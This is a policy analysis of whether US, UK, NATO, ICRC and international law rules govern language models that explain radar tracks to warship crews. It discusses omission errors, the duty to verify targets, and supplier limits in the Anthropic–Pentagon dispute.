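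In the case of the unidentified aircraft, the tracking condition applies to the whole system of crew, software and missile. The people who sent the ship want it to survive and not to kill airline passengers, so the system must be likely to defend the ship if the aircraft is attacking and to hold fire if it is an airliner. USS Vincennes failed this condition in 1988 because its crew fired on an airliner without taking account of its climb, which their consoles showed.

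An explaining model changes which facts the crew learn in time. Let *m* be the chance that its explanation includes a certain fact, and *s* the chance that the crew find the fact themselves when the explanation leaves it out. Their chance of learning it is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*.

The model helps if this is higher than the crew's chance of finding the fact without the model. The numbers in the table are invented, on the assumption that crews search less when they have an explanation, as people did in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

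| Fact | Chance of learning it without the model | *m* | *s* | Chance of learning it with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two airliners failed to reply last week (in an old log) | 20% | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| The aircraft emits only weather radar (on a console) | 95% | 80% | 50% | 90% |

With these numbers, the model strengthens the crew's control when the relevant facts are in old records and weakens it when the crew would have seen them anyway. This is another reason to keep the basic cues on a fixed display and use the model to search the log. The crew would still have to act on what they learned instead of explaining it away.

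The tracing condition is harder to meet because it requires one person who understands enough about both the model and its use. The supplier's engineers may know that the model often drops caveats, but not that the navy treats a missing IFF reply as a serious sign. The commander may know the second fact but not the first. If nobody knows both, nobody can foresee that the model will make airliners that don't reply look hostile. An officer who had tested the model on many tracks and briefed the crew could be that person, but only for as long as the navy kept using that model.

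Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, including its tracking condition, doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting reasons. Protecting the ship favours firing early, while protecting passengers favours waiting. A model that stressed threats would respond to the first reason and neglect the second. The navy would have to set the balance between them in its rules of engagement and then test whether the model's explanations upset it.

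### How far the Pentagon's directive reaches

Under US policy, the people who command and operate a weapon with autonomous functions must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This standard comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the standard requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. What counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon system. This flexibility makes sense because a crew facing a missile seconds away cannot follow the same procedure as a planning staff, but it sets no minimum level of judgment. A commander who fires after reading four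 alarming sentences has exercised some judgment, and the directive contains no way to measure whether it was enough.

The directive also does not require a person to approve every attack. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. That may describe practice, but the text permits weapons that select and engage targets on their own after someone activates them. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems need no senior approval, including those that protect a crewed ship from attacks that leave little time to react, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people.

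Whether the directive covers a language model depends more on where the navy installs it than on what it writes.

| Where the model is | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| On a separate laptop, explaining manuals or intelligence reports | No, because the laptop is not a weapon system |
| In planning software that proposes courses of action | Unclear |
| Inside a ship's combat system, explaining tracks | Probably, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system |
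| Inside a system that selects and engages targets by itself | Yes |

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets, cue them to an operator or rank the ones the operator has selected, provided that the operator still decides which to attack. A model that draws a crew's attention to a track does something close to cueing. If it runs inside the combat system, the navy would probably have to test it, train its operators, give it an interface they can readily understand and retest it after changes. These requirements do not apply if an officer reads the same words on a laptop.

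Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how to classify AI that proposes courses of action. It also notes that AI in the Iran war already automated or advised on steps before and after anyone fires a weapon. Definitions that focus on the weapon may therefore miss the most influential software.

The same analysis describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission, although policy requires an operator to approve each attack. If a US commander wanted to remove that approval, the directive would usually require a senior review, because the drone would move from one defined category to another. As long as the operator still selects the target, changing a language model's role from explaining to recommending needs no senior approval, because the weapon system containing it stays semi-autonomous.

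The directive usefully requires that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain a weapon's technologies and data sources. People must do the explaining, so a model that gives fluent accounts of itself would not meet the requirement if the personnel could not explain the model. But the directive sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be or what it may leave out.

### Principles that cover more software

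The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply to all of its AI, not just weapons. One principle requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and calls for testing within those uses throughout a system's life, which comes closer to a rule on the roles AI may play than the weapons directive does. A navy could define a model's use as explanation and treat a request to rank targets as a new use that needs its own tests.

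That would work only if officials applied the principle strictly. A project office could just as easily define the use as "decision support", which would cover both roles. In 2021 the Pentagon turned the principles into six broader tenets for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some for tactical decision-making. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment.

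The survey points to weak enforcement, although it covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and cannot represent the whole department. The official who led the review told NPR that the tenets are in a memo rather than a department instruction. The division that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. An explanation-only limit based on these principles would depend on monitoring that some of the officials in charge could not confirm.

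### The ordered update and the Senate's draft

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Donald Trump on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the weapons directive, a deadline that passed on 3 September. No public report of a new text has appeared, so the 2023 version is still the latest one available for comparison. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without public notice, because the law requires it to notify only the defence committees in Congress, within 30 days of a change.

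Under the memorandum, the update will have to support the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and the Pentagon must review it every year. Commanders remain accountable for lawful use, and the military must be able to monitor a system's operation and results, and to correct it. These requirements concern who is in charge and whether the system works as intended. A model could meet them and still write one-sided explanations, unless someone defined one-sidedness as a fault.

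The same memorandum also ordered a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, again within 90 days. This policy may matter more for a model that explains. Many of these systems are not weapons, so the policy could regulate a model that summarises intelligence, which the weapons directive does not cover.

Opinions differ on how much the update matters. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would change policy before considering the consequences, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the aircraft identification experiment, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law. His trust is reasonable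 when failures are obvious, as when a missile misses, but less so for summaries, because no one may ever notice what they omit.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed such a law. It finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to have:

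- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or stop the system
- fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

NOTUS reports that a further provision would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. This goes beyond the existing directive because it covers planning as well as weapons, so it might apply to a language model that describes targets to a planning staff. NOTUS also points out that the bill does not describe what the judgment would look like. The committee's list partly answers this, but it covers the means of control rather than how the operator reaches a judgment.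 An operator could have a stop button and monitoring data and still know only what a summary mentioned.

The record-keeping rule would be the most useful part for an explanation-only role, if "data and logic" included the questions officers asked a model and the answers they read. Investigators could then see whether an explanation had left out a cue. If the phrase covered only the weapon's own calculations, the text that persuaded the commander could go unrecorded. Enforcement is also a weak point, because the administration has proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the Pentagon's operational test office, which would check that systems work as expected.

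The provisions were not law in mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a bill the full House had passed with one only the Senate committee had approved. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

### British and NATO principles

British and NATO policies address AI in general rather than weapons specifically. The UK's main rulebook is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies across defence, so it covers a model that only explains. It implements five ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. The ministry also makes named senior officers answerable for responsible AI in their parts of the organisation.

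The rule covers outputs as well as systems, so it applies to the particular paragraph about this aircraft. A crew might satisfy a rule about systems alone by knowing in general how a language model works. Read strictly, the actual rule would require the officer to know what evidence the paragraph rests on and what it might have left out. But "appropriate" is as flexible here as it is in US policy, and a busy project team could take it to mean that the officer finds the text clear.

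NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Member states carry them out through their own procedures. The explainability principle, which calls for AI that people can understand, is the most likely to cause trouble. An armed force could try to comply by adding a language model that describes what its other software is doing. If those descriptions were plausible but didn't match what the software was doing, the force would have met the principle on paper and misled its crews. This is a version of Wood's worry that explanation could become a "check box".

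The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is not legally binding, but 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, and calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. However, the training that Skitka and colleagues tested did not reduce omission errors.

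### The ICRC and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross treats decision support as a concern separate from autonomous weapons. It accepts that the software can help people comply with the law, for example by gathering information about civilians. But it maintains that the software must support human judgement without replacing it, and it warns that speed and automation bias can leave a person with little real part in a decision. This position addresses the software's influence on people more directly than the Pentagon's directive does. However, the ICRC cannot bind states, and its position leaves open how a navy would recognise when support becomes replacement.

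Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the expert group's draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons on 29 October 2026. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had just proposed a mandate to finish a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted one within a year.

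At the conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November, the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). They agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Experts have two years to draft the text, according to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, a few opponents could block what most members wanted. The *Guardian* emphasised Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)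 attributes the outcome to both the United States and Russia.

A stronger mandate would probably not have changed much for a model that only explains. The experts' draft text covers weapons that can identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention. It would not cover a ship whose commander chooses the target and fires, however much the commander relied on a model's explanation. The narrow scope probably helps the talks, since states that disagree about weapons would find it even harder to agree on all military software. But it also means that years of diplomacy may produce no rule about decision support.

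### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict comes closest to regulating what a commander must know. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), an influential restatement of the law of naval warfare by naval and legal experts, includes a similar duty to gather information before attacking. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

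States generally understand "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A navy planning a strike on a building can often take another photograph. The commander of the warship has four minutes, so the only feasible steps are to check the altitude on a console, call the aircraft again, and ask air traffic control about the flight. If the ship were not in an armed conflict, the law of self-defence would apply instead, but the commander would still need good grounds to believe that an attack was under way.

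A language model can add to the list of feasible checks. If it can search a month of logs in seconds, a crew can find out about the two airliners that failed to reply last week, which no crew could have done by hand in the time available. A navy that bought such a model might then have a stronger duty to use it for that search. This is a serious argument for explanation roles and against banning the models from ships altogether.

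The case is harder when a crew asks the model, receives an account that omits the airliners, and fires. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The airliners were in the ship's log, so in one sense the information was available. But the commander had asked a tool that the navy had approved for the purpose, and nothing in its answer looked wrong, so a tribunal might well excuse the commander. Responsibility could then pass to the officials who approved the model, if they knew or should have known that it dropped such facts, or nobody might be responsible. The tracing condition is meant to prevent that last outcome, but the duty of precaution does not guarantee that anyone meets that condition.

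In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. When a ship's commander reads little besides the model's explanation, most of the available information comes from that explanation. If it lists only threatening cues, it can lead the commander to set aside the presumption even if every statement in it is true. Including the evidence on both sides lets the commander judge whether the case for a military objective is strong enough.

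The duty to verify therefore regulates the model's influence indirectly. It doesn't prohibit one-sided explanations, but it prohibits a commander from relying on one alone when a better check is feasible. A navy's procedures could list, for each type of decision, the facts an officer must confirm from a source other than the model. If the officer has four minutes, the list might contain only altitude, IFF and the air route.

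### Whether decision support needs a legal review

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine, before adopting a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether decision support software belongs in any of these categories.

The case against review is that such software doesn't injure anyone. Armed forces do not usually review binoculars, maps or spreadsheets as weapons, although people use all of them to choose targets. No treaty prohibits summaries, so reviewers would have no specific rule to test one against. The Pentagon alone has more than 300 AI projects, so a duty to review everything that might inform an attack could leave lawyers little time for the systems most likely to cause harm.

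By contrast, Klaudia Klonowska argued in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* (2020) that states should also review systems that shape offensive decisions, because those systems can affect whether an attack complies with the law. The comparison with binoculars is weak because binoculars do not select which facts to report, and a user can quickly learn their limits.

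The better argument is for reviewing only some uses of the software. A model that helps an analyst find a page in a radar manual needs no legal weapons review, but the same model becomes part of how the ship fights when it explains tracks to a crew who may fire within minutes. Reviewers would then have to determine whether people using the model that way can still take the precautions the law requires. They would need evidence about crews, such as how often a crew catches an omission in the time available, because the supplier's description of the model would not be enough to settle this.

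The US directive requires legal reviews when the military modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, but that requirement does not cover a model on a laptop. Even if the model were reviewed, the review could soon be out of date. If the military replaces its models within 30 days of a new release, as the Pentagon's January strategy requires, a review of the old model offers limited assurance about how the new one summarises. A practical compromise would be to run each new model on a fixed set of test tracks and repeat the legal review if its summaries omit different information from the old model's.

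### Limits that a supplier sets

Where public rules don't set this limit, a company could write it into its contract or train its model to refuse to make recommendations. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how easily such limits can fail when the customer is a government.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Neither of Anthropic's conditions would have confined Claude to explanation. Claude could have recommended targets without breaking them, as long as a person made the choice. The dispute therefore tests whether a supplier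 can keep any limit at all, not whether confining a model to explanation is workable.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of the two designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, which rests on a different law, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

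The California ruling protects a company's right to argue for limits but doesn't oblige the government to accept them. The appeals ruling weakens supplier limits more, because a company needs some power over how its model behaves to hold it to one role. If that power counts as a security risk, the most conscientious supplier may look the most dangerous. The government's concern is not absurd, since a ship's crew should not lose a tool mid-engagement because a company has changed its mind.

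The White House memorandum turns that concern into purchasing policy. The military must ensure that no company can block, degrade, or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year. The consequences depend on how the supplier limits the model.

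| Type of limit | Likely position under the memorandum |
|---|---|
| The supplier cuts off access after a forbidden use | Contrary to the policy |
| The supplier changes a fielded model so that it stops recommending | Contrary to the policy unless the government knows and approves |
| The model refuses to recommend from the start, and the government knows this when it buys | Not clearly ruled out |
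| The navy itself blocks recommendations | Unaffected |

Under the third row, a company could still sell a model trained only to explain, with documents describing the restriction, and the government could decide whether to buy it. But rival companies would then offer models without the restriction, and under the memorandum, agencies are also to use several suppliers. The restriction would hold only if every supplier adopted it, so it is unlikely to last.

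A limit that a navy sets for itself is less exposed to changes in a supplier's policy than one the supplier sets, but the navy's leaders can repeal it more easily. For models that run offline, like the Brazilian Air Force's assistant, the armed force's own rules are the main protection because the supplier cannot see what users ask. Such rules would be stronger if repeal required reasons, new tests and notice to someone outside the chain of command. US law already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes the weapons directive. The directive has no comparable requirement for an office that allows a model confined to explanation to start making recommendations.

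### Which rules deal with explanation

The rules fall into a pattern once authority to decide is separated from influence on the decision.

| Text | Authority | Influence | Explanations by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive (2023) | Human judgment over the use of force | Rules on testing, training and interfaces, for weapon systems only | No standard |
| US presidential memorandum (2026) | Chain of command and accountable commanders | Systems must be reliable and correctable | No standard |
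| US Senate committee draft (2026) | Human judgment, including in planning attacks | Monitoring data and records | Depends on how officials define the records |
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | People remain responsible | Users need an appropriate understanding | Could limit a model to a defined use |
| UK principles and JSP 936 | Clear human responsibility | Users must understand outputs | Covered, with no test for omissions |
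| NATO principles (2021) | Human responsibility | AI must be understandable | Could encourage explanations that are not faithful |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Human responsibility | Training against automation bias | Covered only as decision support |
| Duty of precaution | Binds those who plan or decide | Requires feasible checks | No direct rule |
| UN mandate (November 2026) | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | Probably outside its scope |

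The firmest rules mostly concern authority. Guidance on influence appears mainly in principles and declarations, where words such as "appropriate" leave whoever runs the project to decide what is required. The main exception is the duty of precaution, which is binding law and concerns what people know before they attack.

Suppose the model gives the commander the alarming account of the aircraft, the commander fires, and the aircraft turns out to be an airliner. A person made the decision, the model recommended nothing, and every sentence it wrote was true. The navy could have complied fully with the US directive. The clearest remaining ground for finding a breach would be that the crew had time for another check and did not make it.
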